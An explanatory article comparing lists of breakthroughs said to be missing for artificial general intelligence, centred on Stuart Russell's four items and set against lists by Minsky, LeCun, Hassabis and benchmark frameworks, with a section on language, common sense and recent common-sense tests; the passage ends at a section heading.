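# The Breakthroughs Still Missing for General AI: Lists of Milestones, Their Independence and Their Use in Forecasts

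## What it means to list the breakthroughs AI still needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers disagree about how far off it is, and some describe the distance as a short list of unsolved problems. Each item is a milestone that AI must reach before it counts as general. The best-known list appears in *Human Compatible* (Viking, 2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The list's four items are language and common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, discovering actions, and managing mental activity.

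Russell thought the remaining problems called for conceptual breakthroughs, meaning new ideas about how to build AI rather than more money, data or computing power for existing ideas. If he was right, nobody can use trends in spending or chip speeds to predict when AGI will arrive. Otherwise, bigger versions of known methods could solve some or all of the problems.

### What counts as general

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any job that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

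Definitions have multiplied since. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort them by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks are anything at all, anything humans can do, or only the part of either that matters. OpenAI's charter requires the system to be able to do the tasks already, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines general-purpose AI, his name for the goal, as AI that can quickly learn to perform at a high level wherever humans, or groups of humans, perform well. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult",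 and check for this by adapting the test batteries that psychologists use on people. They leave out motor skills. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.

"Human-level" is also ambiguous. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, rates a system "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could outperform one of these groups but not the other. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level"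 cannot be used to define anything in a formal theory, because people differ too much in ability, schooling and access to tools to be a fixed point of comparison.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that humans are general at all. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary chess program beats him. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A list of milestones doesn't have to settle this dispute, but it does have to specify whether "general" means able to do tasks or able to learn new ones. If it means able to learn, an AI that stops learning once it is released fails, however much it knows. Under OpenAI's wording, the same AI might pass as long as it did the work.

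### How today's systems are made

The systems people now compare with these definitions are mostly large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages of training.

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights store what the model has learned. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text and have it predict what comes next. Given "the capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the probability of "Paris" is too low, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise it.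 This process is repeated over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has learned grammar and facts without anyone writing them in by hand.

Post-training then makes the base model useful. Developers may continue training it on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded responses more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or, where answers are either right or wrong, as in mathematics and code, from an automatic check. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2025 such models solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

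Once the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed during use, though developers do release updated versions. New information goes into the context window, the text the model can attend to at one time. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), the window holds the developer's standing instructions, any worked examples and the record of the tools the model has used. The model can learn a new rule from the window and apply it at once without changing its weights. Information that no longer fits is lost unless it has been saved in an outside store. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

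Researchers are working on solutions. On 27 October 2026, Google Research described a method that moves what a model learned in use into its weights during a scheduled offline phase. The method is still research and is not yet in a product, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*.

A paradigm is a family of methods that researchers develop together. The current one consists mainly of training large neural networks, first on data and then with rewards. Scaling means improving these networks by increasing computing power, data or model size.

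### Russell's list and his reasons for it

Russell was sceptical that scaling would be enough. On page 77 of *Human Compatible* he takes the phrase "conceptual breakthroughs" from John McCarthy, an AI pioneer, who said in a 1977 interview that the field needed them. McCarthy called for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and guessed that it would take between five and 500 years. Russell concludes that the date is inherently unpredictable. He compares AI with nuclear physics, where Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction within hours of Ernest Rutherford's declaring that extracting energy from atoms was impossible. If AI needed only one such idea, superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly. Russell was "fairly confident" of some breathing space because he thought it needed several.

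He gets to the particular ideas by way of a thought experiment on page 78. Put AI's leading experts in one team, give them unlimited resources, and ask them to build a human-level system by combining the best ideas of 2019. They would fail, Russell writes, and the system "would break in the real world". It would not understand what was going on around it, could not predict the consequences of its actions and would not know what people wanted, so it would do stupid things. The ways in which it would break tell researchers what is missing. He describes four problems:

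- Language and common sense (pp. 79–82): a machine should understand text well enough to absorb what people have written down, which takes a good deal of prior knowledge about the world.
- Cumulative learning of concepts and theories (pp. 82–87): it should use what it already knows to form new concepts and theories, which then make the next round of learning easier.
- Discovering actions (pp. 87–90): it should work out for itself reusable large actions, such as standing up, from the tiny steps that compose them, so that it can plan far ahead.
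- Managing mental activity (pp. 90–92): it should choose what to think about next, so that its computation goes where it improves decisions.

Russell says there may be more after these, "but not very many more" (p. 78). After discussing the four, he imagines a machine that has them all. It would absorb vast amounts of information, improve its models of the world, reuse its own solutions and plan effectively over longer and longer periods. He concludes that nothing else of great significance is obviously missing (pp. 92–93), at least for a system to achieve its objectives effectively, but adds that the only way to be sure is to build it and see. Most of the book is about a separate problem, whether those objectives would be the right ones.

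Asking how a system would break is a good way to find the nearest problems, but it would not reveal a problem that appears only after the first four are solved. The thought experiment therefore does not establish that few breakthroughs remain, which is an experienced researcher's judgement.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone, without the breakthroughs Russell outlines. He took this to be the implicit belief behind the research at OpenAI and DeepMind. Russell maintained his view in 2022, writing that language models processed thousands of times more text than any human has read, yet their understanding was still "brittle and often parrot-like". He expected the field to move back within a decade towards modular systems based on logic and probability theory, though he acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed.

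Four years later, that swing had not happened. Most leading models use the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and that network design dates from 2017. Russell's imaginary team would have had it, along with pre-training on text and reinforcement learning. This supports Shah's case but does not refute Russell's, because the same report attributes much of the recent improvement to new post-training techniques and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. A reader who counts training a model to reason step by step as a conceptual breakthrough can say that Russell was right to expect some, while one who considers it a well-funded use of old ideas will side with Shah. The argument on page 78 depends on a sharper boundary between ideas and resources than there is.

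### Capabilities, mechanisms and properties

Items on these lists also differ in kind, which determines what would count as meeting them. A capability is something a system can do, such as learning on the job. A mechanism is a way of doing something, such as a method that builds a hierarchy of actions. A property, such as consistency, describes how the system behaves across everything it does.

Burnell and colleagues deliberately list only capabilities. Their ten faculties, which include perception, memory and reasoning, describe what a system accomplishes and leave open how, a distinction they take from the vision scientist David Marr. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the same principle from the "Levels of AGI" framework. One reason to list capabilities is that machines need not work as people do. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will prove irrelevant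 to artificial systems, in which case a list of mechanisms borrowed from humans would include things nobody needs to build. The disadvantage is that a capability such as "plans well" doesn't give researchers something definite to work on, as a mechanism does.

Properties are easy to overlook because no single task tests for them. One is reliability. The psychologist Gary Marcus's definition of AGI, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), asks for reliability comparable to that of human intelligence, as well as generality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that present systems sometimes give different answers to identical questions. A model that solves a problem on Monday and fails it on Tuesday has the capability, in a sense, but lacks the property. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another property, an even spread of competence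 with no essential faculty so weak that it rules out real generality. An average score hides such weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% on their own scale with zero for long-term memory storage, and would then be functionally amnesiac.

Russell's list contains no properties, although the failures he started from look very much like unreliability. Language understanding is a capability. The other three items mix what a machine should do with how it might do it. Discovering actions is the closest to a mechanism, because Russell writes that the main missing piece is "a method for constructing the hierarchy of abstract actions" (p. 89).

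Learning on the job shows why this matters. Suppose a user tells a coding assistant that her firm writes dates with the day first. The obvious way to remember this would be a lasting change to the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a long-term memory might take roughly that form. Commercial assistants mostly keep the correction in the context window, or rely on the surrounding software to save it in a file and load it again the next day. Either way, the assistant gets the dates right later that day, so anyone testing it over a single day would conclude that it can learn on the job.

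Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, a score of zero for long-term memory storage, even though users were working around the gap by loading entire codebases into its context window. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) measures how much knowledge is lost. When the window fills up, coding assistants typically summarise its contents and continue from the summary. After three rounds of summarising, 36.8% of the knowledge survived, compared with 80.4% when the researchers moved it into the model's weights. This result covers only one technique, and better note-keeping might narrow the difference. Still, the workaround clearly works for an afternoon and degrades over longer periods, so whether a model appears to have reached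 the milestone depends on how long the test runs.

Someone who waits for the mechanism may therefore miss the capability if it arrives by another route, but checking only the capability risks declaring the item met too soon. Russell has described one of his items both ways. In the book, it is the method for building a hierarchy of actions. In an interview with getAbstract, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he asks for "systems capable of reasoning and planning over long time scales" and calls this the most important of the four. If an AI completed a month-long project but nobody could find a hierarchy of actions inside it, it would meet the interview's version of the item, while the book's version would remain open.

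## The lists researchers have drawn up and how they differ

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, broke intelligence into parts before Russell did. His 1961 paper "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" divided the work of making computers solve hard problems into five areas: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Search came first because a computer can in principle try every possible solution, though on any interesting problem this takes far too long. Pattern recognition, learning and planning were ways to reduce the number of solutions it had to try, and induction was how a machine would build a model of its surroundings. Minsky was organizing a young field's research, not counting the steps left before general AI. People do read later lists as such counts, so it matters how their makers arrived at them.

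### Asking the experts

Between 2019 and early 2020, an interviewer asked 25 experts what stood between deep learning and human-level AI. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the method used to build LLMs. "Human-level" meant performing about as well as average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other areas of computer science, and the rest were philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and one engineer. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and included questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do and which limitations other people seemed to overlook.

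The experts named 40 limitations between them. Some were narrow, such as how easily someone can fool a network by tampering with its input, and others were as broad as conscious perception. The interviewer did not sort the answers into categories and kept each expert's own terms, even where two experts might have been describing the same problem.

The interviews also turned up five questions on which optimists and pessimists drew opposite conclusions:

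- Do neural networks form abstract concepts effectively?
- Should their ability to generalise make anyone optimistic?
- Can they build causal explanations of the world, and do they need to?
- Will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Must a machine learn by intervening in the real world?

On generalisation, for instance, optimists pointed out that trained networks handle unseen test data well, while pessimists pointed out that each new feature requires a disproportionate amount of extra data.

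The interviewer chose people for the variety of their arguments, so the results cannot show how many experts hold any of these views. Most of the 25 worked in or near London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley, and most were already familiar with the idea of human-level AI. The interviews ended before OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, so some of the 40 limitations they described in the networks of that time may since have been overcome.

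AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, compiled in 2019, lists six capacities that published critics thought known methods could not easily produce: causal models, compositionality (combining known parts into new wholes), symbolic rules, hierarchical structure such as that of language, transfer of lessons from one task to another, and common sense. The compilers started from criticisms they already knew and asked colleagues for more.

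### Lists that lead to a proposal

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out three challenges in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022). Machines should learn to represent the world, predict it and act in it largely by observation, as an infant learns that unsupported objects fall. They should reason and plan in ways compatible with gradient-based learning, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's weights. They should also represent what they perceive and what they plan to do at several levels of detail and over several timescales. LeCun proposed a design to meet these challenges, built around a world model that predicts how the system's surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions.

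Boris Kriuk's list has the same relation to a proposal. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, names seven open problems that any plausible AGI would have to overcome:

- learning from as little data as people need;
- generalising to situations unlike the training data;
- combining known concepts into new structures;
- learning continually without losing old knowledge;
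- knowing what it does and doesn't know;
- inferring what people want from incomplete instructions;
- adapting to a changed environment without human help.

Kriuk argues that progress towards AGI consists in removing hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose for a system because it cannot work them out itself. His seventh problem restates this thesis as a gap in current AI. He doesn't claim his list is exhaustive, and he reports the objection that definitions of AGI that list capabilities are never complete.

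When researchers list the problems they hope to solve with a particular design, the list depends on that design. If LeCun is wrong that machines need an explicit world model, for example, part of his first challenge may turn out to be optional. Such lists are still legitimate, since a researcher who has thought hard about a design probably understands what it is for.

### Hassabis's changing list

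Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has given several lists in interviews and talks, and they show how his opinion has changed. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Under his demanding definition, AGI must exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including those of Einstein and Mozart.

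In January 2025 Demis Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), that models lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. He also said that they were strong in some areas but surprisingly weak in others, and that they could not invent their own hypotheses. He doubted that a machine could have invented Go, even though one could play it at the level of a world champion.

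By the end of that year, Hassabis was talking about world models and continual learning, meaning learning that continues after deployment. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, highlights both from a Google DeepMind podcast. The post notes that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably, so continual learning may partly be a new name for long-term memory.

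In January 2026, Hassabis said in Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026) that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He named continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only what is important, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He again described world models as necessary for planning over years, as when a person takes a degree to get a better job a decade later. He also wanted physical intelligence, which he thought robotics was still far from achieving.

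About three weeks later, at a summit in New Delhi, Hassabis named the gaps as consistency, continual learning and long-term planning, Business Standard reported. He complained that systems that can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad could still get elementary mathematics wrong if the question was phrased a certain way. He also said creativity remained a high bar, because finding the right question is harder than answering it. In April, talking to the start-up investor Y Combinator, he pointed to continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026).

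The most recent and shortest list comes from the directors of an in-house think tank that Google DeepMind opened in September 2026. Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika wrote that AI still lacked consistency and creativity and that they expected these gaps to close soon, as the French article *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* reports.

Consistency and creativity have stayed on the lists from the first to the latest. Memory or continual learning appeared on every list until April 2026 but is missing from the September one. Planning was described as "hierarchical" in January 2025 and "long-term" a year later, and it last appeared in February 2026. Reasoning was missing that February but returned in April.

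The changes in Hassabis's lists are better evidence of what was on his mind than of which problems his laboratory had dealt with. He was answering different questions for different audiences, and the April and September accounts are French summaries of what he said or wrote in English. He doesn't seem to have announced that anyone had solved continual learning, and 24matins was still giving the April list in October as what held AGI back.

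### Lists borrowed from psychology

Two lists take their items from the study of people. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed it over more than a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which test scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, an underlying ability may explain the pattern.

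The result is ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth up to ten points, for a total of 100. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, with zeros for reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored 57. Most of the improvement came from reasoning (zero to seven), mathematics (four to ten) and hearing (zero to six).

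Scores in three domains did not change. Speed stayed at three, retrieval (which includes not making facts up) at four, and storage at zero. The storage tests include applying a user's correction later without a reminder, remembering a procedure by its name, and recalling the gist of a film. GPT-5 also scored only four points each for working memory and vision. These results show that a total can double while the lowest score stays the same, but they are for a 2025 model and shouldn't be taken to describe later ones.

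Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (abilities, such as planning, that keep behaviour directed at a goal). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The team hypothesises that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

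So far this is a plan for measurement. The team has published profiles only of imaginary systems and reported large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

Both teams started from human cognition but divided it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues make working memory a separate domain, give speed a tenth of the total score, and place theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, under reasoning. Burnell and colleagues count working memory among the executive functions, propose measuring speed alongside the faculties, and place theory of mind under social cognition.

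The results of factor analysis can also be a poor guide to machines, because the method detects abilities that vary from person to person. It would hardly register something nearly all adults do about equally well, even if machines were terrible at it. Giving the same answer to a reworded sum may be an example. Consistency is on almost all of Hassabis's lists but is not an item on either of these two. Burnell and colleagues mention that a system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, but they treat this as measurement noise.

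### Russell's four items against the rest

The table places each list's items under the closest of Russell's four, though many fit only loosely. Reasoning goes in the last column, not under Russell's fourth item, because that item is about choosing what to think about rather than drawing correct conclusions.

| List | Language and common sense | Cumulative learning | Discovering actions | Managing mental activity | Outside the four |
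|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1961 (5 areas) | – | Learning; induction | Planning | Search | Pattern recognition |
| Expert interviews, 2019–20 (5 questions) | – | Abstraction; generalisation; causal explanation | Emergence of planning | – | Learning by intervening |
| AI Impacts (6 capacities) | Common sense; hierarchical structure | Causal models; compositionality; symbolic rules; transfer | – | – | – |
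| LeCun, 2022 (3 challenges) | – | Learning by observation | Planning at several levels | – | World models; reasoning |
| Hassabis, 2025–26 (number varies) | – | Continual learning; memory; inventing hypotheses | Hierarchical and long-term planning | – | Consistency; world models; physical skill; reasoning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (10 domains) | General knowledge; reading and writing | Long-term memory storage | Planning, within reasoning | – | Other reasoning; mathematics; working memory; retrieval; vision; hearing; speed |
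| Burnell and colleagues (10 faculties) | Language, within perception and generation; common sense, within memory | Learning; other memory | Planning, within executive functions | Metacognition; attention; other executive functions | Social cognition; physical skill; other perception and generation; reasoning; problem solving |
| Kriuk (7 problems) | – | Learning from little data; generalisation; composition; continual learning | – | Self-evaluation | Inferring goals; adapting without help |

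Every list has an item that fits under cumulative learning, partly because Russell worded that item so broadly that it covers both remembering a user's correction and inventing a theory of physics. The researchers all think machines learn inadequately, but they identify different problems. Hendrycks and colleagues point to poor retention. Kriuk adds the amount of data machines need, and LeCun wants machines to learn more by watching.

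Planning appears in six of the eight lists, but most of these entries are about making plans, whereas Russell asks how a machine acquires the large reusable actions that make up plans. LeCun's third challenge and the "hierarchical planning" that Hassabis mentioned in January 2025 come closest to his meaning. Russell's item on managing mental activity has the fewest counterparts on the other lists. Minsky's search is one, because the difficulty in search is deciding which possibilities to try, and the psychological idea of metacognition overlaps with it, but neither LeCun nor Hassabis lists it separately.

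World models are a doubtful case in the last column. Russell expects a machine that learns cumulatively to keep improving its model of the world, so he could reply that he has included them, although he describes an outcome while LeCun wants a particular component. Minsky might also have said that induction covers them.

Omitting consistency is a fault. Physical skill and social cognition are also missing, but whether that is a fault depends on the definition of AGI. Hassabis requires physical skill, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out on purpose. Russell treats inferring what people want as a separate problem and devotes most of his book to it.

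### Whether the agreement is evidence

Some of the eight lists are connected through the people behind them or the work they cite. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but when several name the same gap, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent opinions. Gary Marcus, the psychologist, is an author of at least one work cited for each of the six capacities that AI Impacts collected, and he is the only person cited for symbolic rules and hierarchical structure. He also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which Burnell and colleagues cite. Legg, one of those colleagues, now runs an institute with Hassabis.

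Researchers who had never read each other's work would still agree to some extent, because they are looking at the same machines. In 2019, Russell and AI Impacts both had common sense on their lists. GPT-4, released in 2023, got full marks for common sense in the 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Those questions are easy, and a harder test might still reveal failures. But Hassabis does not list common sense in 2025 or 2026. The agreement in 2019 was poor evidence of what would still be missing a few years later, although it was good evidence of what machines could not do at the time.

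Continual learning has better support. Hendrycks and colleagues identified the gap by testing models. Hassabis encounters it in his laboratory's attempt to build general AI, and told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet worked out how to change a model as it is used. Anyone who knows how developers deploy LLMs can also see that the weights normally stay fixed, and that observation doesn't depend on researchers having read the same work.

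This shows that continual learning is missing. Whether AGI needs it depends on whether "general" means able to do tasks or able to learn new ones. Whether continual learning requires a conceptual breakthrough is a separate question. Hassabis thinks it probably does, but he told Kantrowitz that scaling up existing ideas might be enough. An LLM enthusiast and a sceptic could accept the same list of gaps and disagree entirely about what it would take to close them.

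A more direct test of a list is to check whether a low score on an item predicts failure at real work. If systems with poor metacognition regularly failed at long projects and systems with good metacognition did not, that would justify including metacognition on the list. Burnell and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect such links for each faculty on their list, but say researchers have yet to demonstrate them.

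### Why the count varies

LeCun lists three items, Russell four, Kriuk seven, and the interviewed experts 40. Much of the difference comes from how finely each list divides the problem, so a shorter list doesn't necessarily reflect more optimism. Russell's cumulative learning covers four of Kriuk's seven items, and Burnell and colleagues distinguish six kinds of learning, from forming concepts to learning a skill by watching someone else. Hassabis lists planning as a main item, while Hendrycks and colleagues list it as one of five abilities within on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten domains.

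How a list is made affects its length. Interviewing 25 people and keeping everyone's wording will produce a long list, while one author writing for general readers will look for a short one. According to the interview study, some of its 40 limitations overlap, so the true number might be much smaller, but it might also be larger because some problems are still unknown.

How a list divides abilities affects scores as well as the number of items. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their domains equally and treat long-term memory storage and retrieval as separate domains, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the total. If they had combined the two and averaged the marks, GPT-5 would have scored about 61% instead of 57%. If they had also left out speed, as Burnell and colleagues do, it would have scored 65%. GPT-4 would have scored about 28% in both cases. Together, the two changes would have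 widened the gap between the models from 30 points to more than 37, with the same test results.

To judge how far away AGI is, it would help to know how many separate advances remain, but an item on a list need not correspond to one advance. In January 2026, Hassabis spoke of one or two breakthroughs and then named four things they should provide. He may have been speaking loosely, but the two numbers are compatible, because a model that learned continually might need no separate invention for memory and might also get by with a smaller context window. A single item such as "reasoning" could also cover several problems that nobody will tell apart until someone solves the first of them.

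## Language and common sense

Russell's first item is the easiest of the four to check, because researchers were already testing machines on it when he wrote. In *Human Compatible* (pp. 79–82), he wants the machine to learn from what people have written because he thinks rediscovering all that knowledge from raw sensory data would be impractical.

Some of this knowledge is in the words themselves. Russell compares copper with "arglebarglium", his name for an equally large collection of atoms picked at random. Copper has a density, a melting point and many uses, while there is essentially nothing to say about arglebarglium. People have already worked out which things are worth naming, and a machine that learns their language learns this too.

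In 2019, machines could extract simple facts from clear statements. IBM's Watson did this well enough to beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Russell writes that such systems could not follow long chains of reasoning through several sources. His example of a task well out of reach is to read every available document up to the end of 1973, then assess, with explanations, how the Watergate impeachment process against President Nixon would probably end (p. 80).

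### Why reading was hard to start

Even a question from a fourth-grade science test shows the difficulty. It describes children planning a roller-skate race and asks which surface would be best: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. The machine has to parse the sentences and infer two things the question doesn't state. People will be wearing the skates, so this isn't a race between skates, and the "surface" is what they skate on, not what the spectators sit on. Russell adds that the answer might change if the people planning the race were sadistic army trainers.

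Reading therefore requires knowledge that itself comes largely from reading. Russell reports that when a machine starts with easy text and uses what it learns to read harder text, it tends to get worse at reading (p. 81). Most of what it picks up is wrong, which makes it misread the next text and pick up more errors.

His example is NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a Carnegie Mellon University project that acquired over 120 million beliefs between 2010 and 2018 by reading English text on the web. It assigned high confidence to only 3 percent of them, and human experts regularly had to remove false or meaningless ones, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States.

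Russell still thought the basic process was right, though he suspected that no single breakthrough would make it work. He expected researchers to help by supplying a good deal of knowledge by hand. They could also give the machine richer ways to represent facts, including causes, complex events and people's beliefs, and improve how it handled uncertainty about what words and sentences mean.

### How text prediction broke the circle

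Russell used the roller-skate question to illustrate Project Aristo, the Allen Institute for AI's attempt to build a system that could pass school science exams. In September 2019, around the time his book appeared, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues announced in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) that Aristo had scored 91.6% on eighth-grade multiple-choice questions without diagrams, compared with 59.3% for the best system in 2016. On three recent fourth-grade exams that the team had kept out of its data, Aristo averaged 92.8%.

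Aristo combined eight programs. Some searched for sentences that stated an answer, and one used a store of 50,000 statements about how one quantity affects another. But most of the performance came from two programs built on language models, which had learned by filling in missing words in large amounts of text. The team had also trained these models on reading and science questions and gave them relevant sentences to consult, so their performance did not come only from learning to predict missing words. Later LLMs needed much less of this help.

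Training a model to predict words rewards common sense. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) gives this sentence as an example of common-sense testing: "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." A person knows at once that "it" is the trophy. If a model in training meets the variant "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the suitcase is too", common sense helps it predict the next word, "small".

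The training algorithm penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. If the model has learned only that "large" and "small" both often follow "too", it might give each a probability of one half, for a penalty of 1 bit. If its weights contain something equivalent to the rule that a container must be bigger than its contents, it might give "small" a probability of 95%, for a penalty of about 0.07 bits. The same rule improves its predictions about sofas in doorways and feet in shoes, so learning such rules lowers the model's penalty over billions of examples.

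This also suggests why prediction succeeded where NELL got stuck. NELL interpreted new text using its own earlier conclusions, so its mistakes led to more mistakes. In pre-training, the algorithm compares each guess with what a person wrote, and a bad guess leads to a correction instead of being used to interpret later text. The model can also learn from a sentence without first deciding what it means.

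Developers did not have to enter facts by hand or design a richer way of representing them. Russell's third suggestion was closer to what they did, since a model that assigns a probability to every possible next word is, in a sense, handling uncertainty, although nobody built in a separate way to handle ambiguous meanings.

Training a model to predict text also rewards shortcuts that usually work. People who write about going somewhere 50 metres away usually walk, so a model that learns this will predict most such texts correctly. But it may then advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though they need to bring the car.

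### What the tests show

Researchers had built many common-sense tests by 2020. In WinoGrande, a model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to. In HellaSwag, it must choose a plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Physical IQA tests whether it knows how people use objects. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that leading models now come close to human scores on most such tests.

Those scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 openly available models four of the older tests and eight tasks that need common sense in context. High scores on the tests helped predict which models would do well at tracking a character's false belief or the physical consequences of an action, even after allowing for model size and general ability. They did little to predict which models would recognise types of sarcasm. Cleaned-up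 versions of the tests predicted no better. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier and some of the task sets were small, so the study is more informative about the tests than about the best current systems.

The failures that attracted attention in 2026 came from questions simple enough to fit in a social media post. In February, the AI company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. TechRider.ro's *Testul de logică care a pus în încurcătură 53 de modele AI* reports that 42 of them recommended walking, which would leave the car at home, typically because the distance was short and walking saves fuel. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, only 71.5% of 10,000 people said to drive, though they still did better than 48 of the 53 models.

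Tang wrote a hundred questions of this type and asked eight models each one ten times. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Claude Opus 4.6, using extended reasoning, did best, with 80.3% of its answers correct, but it got only 74.0% of the questions right on all ten attempts. Extended reasoning added about three points overall but made results worse in some categories. Tang attributes the errors to models failing to use knowledge they have, such as that a car must be present for someone to repair it, when a familiar pattern suggests another answer.

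Tang chose the question types partly from known failures and did not formally test people, so the scores don't show how often models go wrong in ordinary use. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and puzzles about space, time and social situations, does have a human baseline from nine people, who averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.7%, and by late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%. A September 2026 snapshot in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, although Tabbit could not recheck the original source. The improvement since o1-preview matters more than the three-point lead over people, which means little because each person answered only 25 questions.

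OpenAI has also reported rapid improvement on everyday tasks such as budgeting and shopping. On its own benchmark of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2 from December 2025, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Users who knew the tasks well helped write the marking criteria, but OpenAI was testing its own product.

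Current models do much worse when they have to apply common sense to what they see. In October 2026, Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian published a test of 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who in a room has unspoken authority. The Russian article *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) reports that people scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. The testers attributed 94% of the errors to missed visual cues and 5% to faulty logic. Letting the models reason for longer did not help.

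### Whether this counts as meeting the milestone

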